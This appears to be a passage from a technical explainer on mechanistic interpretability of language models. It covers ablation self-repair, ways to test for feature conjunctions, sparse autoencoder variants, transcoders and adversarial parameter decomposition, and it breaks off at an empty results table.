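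Later components can also change their behaviour after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows that when researchers removed one attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the second layer made up for about 70% of what was lost. Suppose a main head adds 1 to a logit, and a backup adds 0.7 only when the main head is missing. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, removing the main head alone lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1. These results look like an OR gate, even though the backup adds nothing when the model runs normally.

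When other components compensate for a removed one, they can hide most of its importance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from several models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' improvement on repeated text, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large.

Removing a head can also seem to activate a backup when it only stops a later neuron from partly cancelling the head's output. Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe such neurons in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. We might then conclude that something had replaced 70% of the head's contribution, although no backup exists.

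Normalisation has a similar effect. Before the final readout, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in a token's logit:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}},$$

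where $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head was adding 0.5, and $S$ falls from 10 to 9.8. The first term is 0.31 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.20. Rescaling has made up for about 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect across several language models, although this figure is rough and varies a lot between tokens. They recommend avoiding zero ablation because setting the head's output to zero changes the length of the stream more than replacing that output with the head's output on other text.

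Small changes in length hide single effects more than they create interactions. If a second, identical head also lowers $S$ by 0.2, removing both heads lowers the logit by 0.417, close to the 0.408 total from removing each one separately. Normalisation creates a large interaction only when the removed parts make up much of the stream.

Saturation is harder to classify because whether the features appear to interact depends on the scale, as it does with logits and probabilities. In the attention example, the two features look like an OR gate if we measure the attention weight, but their effects on the score are exactly additive. The softmax creates the interaction, and no component detects the combination.

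### Checking a suspected conjunction

The following steps distinguish these cases from a real conjunction when both features are at the same layer and position. Otherwise, we should use path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs unchanged.

1. **Run all four combinations.** Patch in neither feature, each one alone, and both, and record the difference between two tokens' logits. A strict conjunction gives the same result for the first three and a different one for the fourth. Where real prompts with the same combinations exist, compare the results with those.
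2. **Fix the normalisation.** Repeat the four runs with every normalisation factor held at its value from the run with neither feature. If the interaction disappears, rescaling produced it.
3. **Measure before saturation.** If the features affect an attention head, check whether their effects on its scores are additive.
4. **Find the component responsible.** Hold all the later components at their values from the run with neither feature, then release them one at a time or in small groups. If the interaction returns when we release a particular neuron, that neuron may be the gate.
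5. **Observe it without intervening.** On ordinary prompts, a gate should respond when both features are present and not when only one is. A backup head changes its behaviour only after an ablation.

Step 4 has to release components gradually, because holding all of them fixed would remove a real conjunction along with any compensation. This can still fail if the network spreads the conjunction over many neurons, none of which has much effect alone. Releasing a whole layer at a time would then show which layer combines the features, but not which neurons.

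## Representing conjunctions in a decomposition

Once we confirm that a network responds to a conjunction of two features, we must decide how the decomposition should describe it. We could give the pair its own latent, keep a separate latent for each feature and add a term for their interaction, or treat the features as one multidimensional block. The best choice depends on what the later layers do with the pair.

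### When a pair deserves its own latent

An SAE has far too many pairs of latents to give each pair its own latent, so we need a rule for choosing which pairs get one. A reasonable rule is to add a latent for a pair only if later layers read the pair as a unit, rather than reading the two features separately and combining them.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) gives the example of "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan". A model could compute the AND of these with one neuron and write the result along a new direction, which later layers can use to recall facts about the basketball player. Before that neuron, the activation contains only the two names, so a latent for the pair would be wrong. After it, the activation has three parts (Michael, Jordan, pair).

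To find the third part, we can take the mixed difference of whole activations instead of outputs:

$$x_{\text{Michael Jordan}} - x_{\text{Michael Smith}} - x_{\text{David Jordan}} + x_{\text{David Smith}}.$$

In this example, the result is $(1,1,1) - (1,0,0) - (0,1,0) + (0,0,0) = (0,0,1)$. If the result is zero, the layer has no separate direction for the pair, and any later response to the pair must come from combining the names.

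If it isn't zero, we still need to know whether later layers use it. Suppose the output is a score for "basketball". We can remove the third part while both names are present, or add it when one name is missing:

| Activation | Score if later layers read the pair | Score if later layers combine the names |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), as on normal text | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), pair removed | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1), pair added without "Jordan" | 1 | 0 |

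On normal text the two networks give the same output, because the third part is present exactly when both names are. Only the edited activations show which network's decomposition should include a latent for the pair. A real model may work partly like each network, in which case its scores would fall between these values.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

A layer can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons, so we can't find the conjunctions by looking for one neuron for each. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute the AND of every pair among $m$ on/off features with far fewer neurons than pairs, when only a few features are active at a time.

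The obvious solution uses a neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ for each pair of features. In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two particular features, we average the outputs of all the neurons that take input from both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 10% chance of connecting to any given feature. A pair then shares about 100 neurons. With three features active in total, the average readings are:

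| Active features | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.1 |
| One member and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.03 |

The readings are slightly too high because other active features also activate some of the neurons, but a threshold of about 0.7 would usually give the right answer. The layer provides readings for 499,500 pairs with a fiftieth of the neurons the obvious solution needs.

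Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. If we halve the chance of a connection, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but each pair then shares only 25 neurons. We would need 40,000 neurons to get back to 100 shared neurons per pair. This is why the number of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' theorem grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed.

For a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$ when each input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ when the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results describe growth as $m$ becomes very large and are a poor guide to practical sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the factor $\log_2^8 m$ in the first result is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula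 would give $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ neurons, five times the number of pairs of features.

Errors matter more in deep networks, where each layer's approximate answers become the next layer's inputs and the errors can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. This doubles the depth, and the width grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$ if the number of active features stays fixed. If real networks correct errors in a similar way, a small component along some direction may have no effect on the output, even if a probe can read it. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence for this from GPT-2 small, where small changes to an activation often barely affect the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer evidence from perturbing large language models.

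Training may not produce the solution that a construction describes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each input over five to seven neurons and handled all of them approximately. This resembles Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, although the task doesn't involve ANDs. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the all-pairs AND task itself learned a dense circuit instead of a sparse one.

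### Why a readable pair is not enough

A linear probe can read the AND of two features even if the network never computed it. If each feature has its own direction, the probe can add the two dot products and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. A rule that gives a latent to every pair whose AND a probe can read would therefore accept far too many pairs.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide an activation must be for this to work on all pairs at once when the features have random directions. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give about 2,600 dimensions if the threshold is 1.5 and the expected number of wrong answers must approach zero, and about 1,400 if we choose the best threshold and require only that all the answers are right with high probability. The second requirement is weaker because errors occur in clusters. One badly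 misread feature can cause errors in many of its pairs, which raises the expected number of errors even if this rarely happens. The formulas are only approximate at this size, but activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, which is in the same range.

Even a layer with random weights makes the AND of two features readable. For example, suppose four ReLU neurons take the features red and square as inputs, with weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. They output 2, 0, 0 and 0 for a red square, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for a red circle, and 1, 0, 0 and 1 for a blue square. Subtracting the average of the last two neurons from the average of the first two gives the AND, which is 1 for the red square and 0 for the others. A wide random layer has many neurons with each pattern of signs, and Hänni and colleagues prove that a similar readout works in such a layer for every pair of features.

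Tailoring a network to particular ANDs takes more parameters. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a network needs at least on the order of $k \log k$ bits of parameters to be able to compute any chosen list of $k$ ANDs, which is about as many bits as it takes to write down the list. So a probe may be able to read millions of pairs, but we should expect the network to make specific use of far fewer.

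### The XOR puzzle

Marks found a more surprising case involving XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present. If an activation stores only the two features, along separate directions, no linear probe can read their XOR, because no straight line separates $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

Marks used statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on new statements. The model has no obvious reason to compute this. Probes could also detect the XOR of two arbitrary words, "true" and "banana", at the end of a prompt.

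The first reply to the post suggests that the model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose red alone adds $(1,0,0)$ and square alone adds $(0,1,0)$, but interference makes them add $(1,1,0.1)$ together. If $r$ and $s$ are 1 when red and square are present and 0 otherwise, the third coordinate is $0.1\,rs$. The XOR equals $r + s - 2rs$, so a linear probe with weights $(1, 1, -20)$ computes it exactly. Even this small interference is enough for a probe to read the XOR, as long as the third coordinate has little noise.

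Marks prefers a similar explanation, in which the probe combines weak signals from many features that the model computes for other reasons. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the XORs could be the kind of by-product that random layers produce. Marks had already rejected pure chance after repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The effect may also vary between models. When another commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model, probes read the individual features with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%.

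Some evidence suggests that the XOR directions are weaker than the others. In data where $b$ is always false, $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ are the same. If both were equally strong, a probe trained on that data to detect $a$ would rely on them equally. When $b$ became true, they would disagree and cancel, and accuracy would drop to 50%. Probes often generalise much better than this. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" were also among the top three principal components, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

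None of these experiments tests whether the model uses the XOR. Marks says that the post counts a feature as linearly represented if a probe can read it, a weaker meaning than usual. To justify a latent for the XOR, we would have to change the activation along the XOR direction, as in the Michael Jordan test, and find that later layers respond as if the XOR had changed.

### Interaction terms in the decoder

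Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep latents for single features and add terms for pairs and triples. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE, but the decoder becomes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k g_{ijk}.$$

The first sum is the usual one. In the second, each pair of active latents adds a vector $b_{ij}$ scaled by the product of their values. The third does the same for triples.

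If every pair had its own vector, an SAE with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small would need about 100 billion extra numbers. PolySAE avoids this by giving each latent a short list of coordinates $u_i$ and building all the pair vectors from 64 shared directions $c_r$:

$$b_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} u_{ir}\,u_{jr}\,c_r .$$

In practice, the decoder adds up the active latents' coordinates and squares each total. With a single shared direction and coordinates of 0.6 for "star" and 0.8 for "coffee", it computes

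$$(0.6 z_s + 0.8 z_c)^2 = 0.36 z_s^2 + 0.64 z_c^2 + 0.96 z_s z_c .$$

The last term is the interaction. The other two also appear when only one latent is active, but for on/off latents the ordinary linear terms can cancel them. The change adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE with 25 million, roughly 3%. However, pairs can't vary freely, because all of their vectors lie in the same 64-dimensional space.

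Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three kinds of ordinary SAE on four language models. They tested how well the best single latent could identify labelled categories, such as a text's language or a person's occupation. PolySAE's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 points higher. The difference was over 10 points on GPT-2 small but only about 3 on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction error and the models' loss were about the same.

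Some of the latent pairs PolySAE learned are easy to interpret. The latents for "star" and "coffee" interact on the word "Starbucks", and those for "genetic" and "mod" interact on "genetically-modified". The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents were active together, while the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with it. But this comparison favours PolySAE, because covariance is calculated from the latents' joint activity, while PolySAE's interaction strengths come from its weights.

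The main limitation is that these terms describe how an activation is put together, not how later layers use it. Ordinary SAEs have the same limitation, because they and PolySAE are both trained on reconstruction error. In a steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two single latents to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a related word, such as "Keystone" for "Canada" and "oil", became more likely. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts, but the experiment left out the pair vectors, so it doesn't show whether later layers use them.

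### Reading pair terms from the model's weights

In some layers, we can calculate the interactions from the network's own weights instead of fitting them. One case is the bilinear layer, whose outputs have the form $x^\top Q x$. If we write the activation as $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i z_i^2\, d_i^\top Q d_i + 2 \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, d_i^\top Q d_j .$$

The number $2\,d_i^\top Q d_j$ is the exact interaction between latents $i$ and $j$ for that output. Unlike PolySAE's terms, it describes how the layer uses the pair.

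Pearce and colleagues used this to study a small model trained on children's stories. One output latent makes positive words more likely after a negation such as "not". Its largest pair terms join latents for negation with latents that predict negative words, and each kind of latent has almost no effect on its own. The layer therefore computes something close to an AND, changing the prediction from negative to positive only when both are present. The matrix $Q$ has one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one, of nearly equal size. We would expect this from a product, since $xy = (u^2 - v^2)/2$ in the rotated axes used earlier. Here the original features, negation and sentiment, are much easier to understand than the eigenvectors.

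Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand. The method also requires a model with bilinear layers, but the MLPs in most language models have a further nonlinearity. The pair terms are only as meaningful as the latents, which still come from SAEs.

Attention scores have a similar form in ordinary transformers. An attention head compares the activation at the current position, the query, with the activation at an earlier position, the key. Apart from details such as normalisation and the encoding of positions, the score is

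$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j\; d_i^\top W d_j + \text{terms for the SAE's bias and errors},$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the latents active at the two positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this formula on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and "red" and "banana" lowered it. In another group, the signs were reversed. The first group led to the answer "Yes" and the second to "No".

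When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "yellow" and added "red" in the query input of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one. Some of the same heads also checked sums such as $18 + 5 = 23$. Because the heads receive the colour and the fruit from different positions, and one matrix compares many such pairs, a latent for "yellow banana" before these heads would be a mistake. The result of the comparison should have a latent, and the model has later latents for plausible and for inconsistent statements.

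The formula explains a head's scores but not where it attends, because the softmax makes each position's attention depend on every position's score. A pair can raise one position's score and still have little effect on attention if another position's score is much higher.

### Treating features as a block

Sometimes no division into single features is natural. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. We can write day $k$ as

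$$(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)).$$

To move forward by $t$ days, we rotate the point by $t$ sevenths of a full turn. The new first coordinate is $\cos(2\pi k/7)\cos(2\pi t/7) - \sin(2\pi k/7)\sin(2\pi t/7)$, which depends on both old coordinates, each multiplied by a function of $t$. It's much simpler to treat the two coordinates as one variable, the day.

Engels and colleagues define such blocks statistically. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift it to split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together, and irreducible otherwise. An ordinary SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues searched for blocks by clustering latents with high cosine similarity.

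They then tested whether models use the circles. In questions such as "two days from Monday", they moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, the circle found by clustering worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels.

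These results show that the position on the circle affects the answer, but they don't show that the model calculates the answer by rotating the circle. Feucht and colleagues' swaps suggest that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum to a month. GPT-2 also has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so we can't infer from finding a block what the model can do with it.

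Engels and colleagues found few other blocks they could interpret, and they acknowledge that their definition doesn't involve interventions. Grouping features by how strongly they interact would bring the definition closer to the computation, but it could produce blocks so large that they explain almost nothing. If "star" interacts with "coffee", "coffee" with "morning" and "morning" with "newspaper", all four end up in one block. With enough conjunctions, a single block could contain most of the dictionary.

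### Three descriptions of "Starbucks"

Suppose an activation has three parts, for "star", "coffee" and the company. "Starbucks" gives $(1,1,1)$, while a sentence about a film star drinking coffee gives $(1,1,0)$. The three approaches then compare as follows:

| | Latent for the pair | Interaction term | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starbucks" | Three active latents | Two latents and their product | The point (1, 1, 1) |
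| Film star drinking coffee | Two active latents | The same two latents and the same product | The point (1, 1, 0) |
| Changing only the company | Change one latent | Not possible | Move to another point |
| Main cost | Choosing which pairs to include | Pairs share a few directions | Interactions inside the block remain unexplained |

If "star" and "coffee" have the same values in the film star case as in the other case, PolySAE must give both the same reconstruction, even with its interaction term. When the two cases are equally common, its best reconstruction of the third part is 0.5 in each. An interaction term can therefore represent a meaning that appears whenever two features are present, but it can't separate that meaning from mere co-occurrence, although Koromilas and colleagues present this separation as an advantage of their method.

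The third part should have its own latent if later layers use it to recall facts about the company. If the third part doesn't exist and a later neuron combines "star" with "coffee", we should keep the two latents and include the interaction in our description of that neuron. A block seems the weakest choice because "star" and "coffee" usually occur apart and each has many other uses.

To find out which description fits GPT-2, we could estimate the third part with a mixed difference, as in the Michael Jordan example. We would then add that estimate to the activation for an unrelated company's name and check whether the model starts to predict words about coffee shops.

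## Decomposing the computation instead of the activations

A neuron that combines "star" with "coffee" performs a step of the computation, and a dictionary of activations doesn't describe steps. Some methods train sparse parts to imitate the step from one layer to the next. Parameter decomposition goes further and splits up the weights that carry out the step.

### Transcoders

Suppose we have one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and we want to know how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second. The path between them can run through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To avoid this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input $x$ and has to predict the MLP's output:

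$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Each latent reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. So, apart from normalisation, the direct effect of one latent on another in a later layer depends on a single dot product between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads.

The sparsity penalty is the same as in an SAE, so a transcoder can also learn composed latents. Take an MLP that outputs two numbers, one for red and one for square, using a separate neuron for each. A factored transcoder copies this with two latents. A composed one can have a latent for red squares, $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot (1,0,1,0) - 1)$, that writes both numbers, and similar latents for red circles and blue squares. The composed transcoder is exact on all four objects and never has more than one latent active at a time.

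But the composed transcoder describes a computation that the MLP doesn't perform. If we halve the redness of a red square, the activation is $(0.5, 0, 1, 0)$ and the MLP outputs $(0.5, 1)$. The "red square" latent falls to 0.5, so the transcoder outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$, as if the object had also become less square. A composed SAE would at least have described the activations correctly.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder that makes a mistake like this. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number: $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. On random sparse inputs, the transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned a latent for the conjunction of these three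 features, which responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. With this latent, $p$ needs one active latent instead of three, but the original network has no such conjunction and handles each number separately.

The mistake shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Near $p$, each of the network's first three outputs depends only on its own input, but the invented latent makes each depend on all three. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, the invented latent disappeared, although some of the other latents stayed slightly rotated. Olah calls these results very preliminary. In a network with superposition, we probably wouldn't want a perfect match, because a feature spread over ten neurons also brings in small derivatives from the other features that share those neurons.

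*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a Boolean toy model, that transcoders whose latents write to several layers can also go wrong by replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Suppose one layer computes $a$ AND $b$, and the next combines the result with $c$. An early latent could respond to all three inputs together and write the final answer directly. The output would be right, but our description of the computation would omit the intermediate result, $a$ AND $b$.

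### Jacobian SAEs

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues keep a separate SAE on each side of the MLP and train the two together, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the two lists of latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}} \right| .$$

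With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. TopK makes the calculation practical because it leaves only $k$ latents active on each side, and only the derivatives between active latents matter. With $k = 32$, that leaves at most 1,024 entries. On a small model, training a pair with the penalty took 72 minutes, slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

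On Pythia 410M, a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, while the language model's loss was only slightly worse and the latents were about as interpretable. The Jacobians were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained models. This is encouraging because Heap and colleagues had found that the usual interpretability scores barely separate trained models from random ones.

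Derivatives describe only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tried larger ones. They subtracted 1 from an input latent (the median value was 2.5) and compared the result with the derivative's prediction. The two nearly agreed for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of latents. This supports using derivatives to find connections, but it doesn't show that the latents have additive effects. The product $rs$ is linear in $r$ for any fixed $s$, so it would pass this test.

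The penalty doesn't settle the choice between factored and composed latents either. Suppose the MLP passes on colour and shape unchanged. If both SAEs are factored, a red square activates two latents on each side of the MLP, with two connections between them. If both are composed, it activates one latent on each side, with one connection, so the composed pair has the lower penalty. With ten shapes, a composed dictionary would need ten connections to describe one neuron that detects red. But the loss counts only connections between latents active on the same token, so it never counts all ten together.

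### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and Chughtai doubted that the basic version of any public method dealt with all their counterexamples, and one alternative they suggested was to decompose the weights. A weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Part $c$ computes $v_c \cdot x$ from the input $x$ and outputs that multiple of $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. As with activations, we can split a matrix in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

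*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) describes the early versions of parameter decomposition. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) learns components that add up to the whole network's weights, and trains them so that each input needs only the few with the largest estimated effects. Each component is as large as the network, so APD takes a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one components instead, and trains a function to predict which of them each input needs.

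Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, extended SPD into adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Their prediction function is itself a transformer. It looks at the model's activations and gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. Training then runs the model with each part multiplied by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1 .$$

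A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. The KL divergence between the model's output and the original output should stay small for every choice of $r$. Training picks some values of $r$ at random and others by an adversarial search for the values that increase this divergence the most. Whatever is left of $W$ after subtracting all the parts counts as one more part, always with importance 0.

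A penalty on the importances keeps the number of needed parts low, but one rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of parts that did one job when $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions $n$ where a part is needed, roughly as $n \log_2(1+n)$. One part needed at 500 positions has a penalty of 4,484, while two parts each needed at 250 positions have a combined penalty of 3,986, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

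### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

In the earlier example, part A adds 1 to a logit and part B subtracts 1, so they cancel. If a test only removes the unneeded parts all together, we could count both A and B as unneeded. But we have to count both as needed under a method that requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts we remove.

The difference can decide between factored and composed parts. Take a matrix that receives our four-coordinate objects (red, blue, square, circle) and passes on two numbers, one for red and one for square. Later layers use the two numbers separately, and any change in either one matters. The factored parts read $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$. But three composed parts add up to exactly the same matrix:

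| Part | Direction it reads | Writes | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red square" | ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "Red circle" | ½(1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Blue square" | ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last four columns give the number each part reads from each object. For the first three objects, only one part is active. For a blue circle, all three are active and cancel: $-(1,1) + (1,0) + (0,1) = (0,0)$.

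If the unneeded parts only had to be removable all at once, a blue circle would need none of these parts. Over the four objects, the composed version would need three parts in total and the factored version four (two for the red square and one each for the red circle and the blue square), so the method would choose the composed version. If every combination of removals has to work, a blue circle needs all three composed parts, which raises the composed total to six, and the method chooses the factored version.

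In the other network from the earlier example, a single neuron detects red squares. Its weight matrix is one row, $(1,0,1,0)$, which is already a single part. For the other three objects, the neuron outputs 0 however much we weaken this part, so the part is needed only for red squares. An SAE can't distinguish the two networks because their activations are identical, but parameter decomposition gives a different and sensible answer for each.

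The answer still depends on the data. If red squares are more than three times as common as blue circles, the decomposition into composed parts has fewer active parts on average in the first network, even when every combination has to work. The method also can't reject a flawed decomposition unless the data includes inputs that expose its flaws.

### How strict the adversary should be

Random masks can miss the worst combinations. In the example with A and B, two random masks change the logit by 1/3 on average, while an adversary can change it by 1. The gap widens as the number of parts grows. Suppose 5,000 unneeded parts each add 0.001 to a logit and another 5,000 each subtract 0.001. Random masks typically shift the total by about 0.03, but an adversary that removes only the negative parts shifts it by 5.

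But we might not want to count such parts as needed. In a network with superposition, each unused circuit adds a little interference, which is harmless as long as it mostly cancels. An adversary with complete freedom would make nearly every part look important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks for many inputs, so that it has to find flaws that affect many of them instead of exploiting the noise in one.

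### Results on a small language model

They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, but not the embeddings. Of the 38,912 parts available to the method, 9,972 ended up live, meaning they were needed to a measurable degree at least once. On average, 205 of the live parts, or 2.1%, are needed at each token position.

The earlier table of pretraining compute recovered describes this decomposition. The original model's loss is 2.71. The decomposition's loss is 2.72 with all the parts at full strength, 2.84 with the unneeded parts weakened at random, 2.94 with every part of importance 0 removed, and 3.02 with only the parts with importance above 0.5 kept. The compute recovered falls from 82% in the first case to 8% in the last. The parts therefore contain nearly all of the model, but a good deal of its ability depends on parts that the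 method classes as unneeded.

The adversarial tests are less reassuring:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a divergence of about 8, so a longer search finds combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal makes the model much worse than a uniform guess. Some of this may be the harmless interference described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

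They also changed one part by hand. It was active almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. Because they had picked a task that seemed to involve few parts, the result shows only that some parts can be changed on their own.

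### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with VPD's needed parts or with transcoders. They first used transcoders trained in the standard way, each to match its own layer. VPD increased the loss less than these transcoders did for the same number of active pieces, whether counted per matrix or per MLP, and for the same total number of weights in use.

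But VPD is trained on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in a test based on that output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one matched comparison, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD was still more stable: its loss increase hardly changed when the test conditions differed from those in training, while the transcoders' rose sharply. For understanding how the model works, this stability is probably more important than the lowest loss under one set of conditions.

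VPD compares more favourably on feature splitting, which happens when a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones, such as "red square" and "red circle" in place of "red". Free removability should discourage this. If we added a "red square" part to the factored parts and called it the only one needed for red squares, the masks would sometimes switch "red" and "square" back on too, and the output would be too large.

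Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the original number. Every run used 6,500 to 7,000 parts (counted slightly differently from the figure above), and the loss and sparsity stayed about the same. Transcoders used nearly all of their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

They then looked for parts in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one. The share was 57% for transcoders with one output layer and 2.7% for VPD. This second test is weaker evidence than the steady number of live parts, because VPD's parts often have no close match even in a run with a different random start. The average cosine similarity between the direction a part writes and its best match in such a run was only 0.48, below the 0.5 that the splitting test required.

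### Larger models

VPD has so far done badly in an outside test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) used it to decompose one weight matrix in each of three models. The paper then tested whether a language model, shown four passages that activated one part and one that activated a different part, could find the odd one out, a task on which guessing scores 0.20.

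| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
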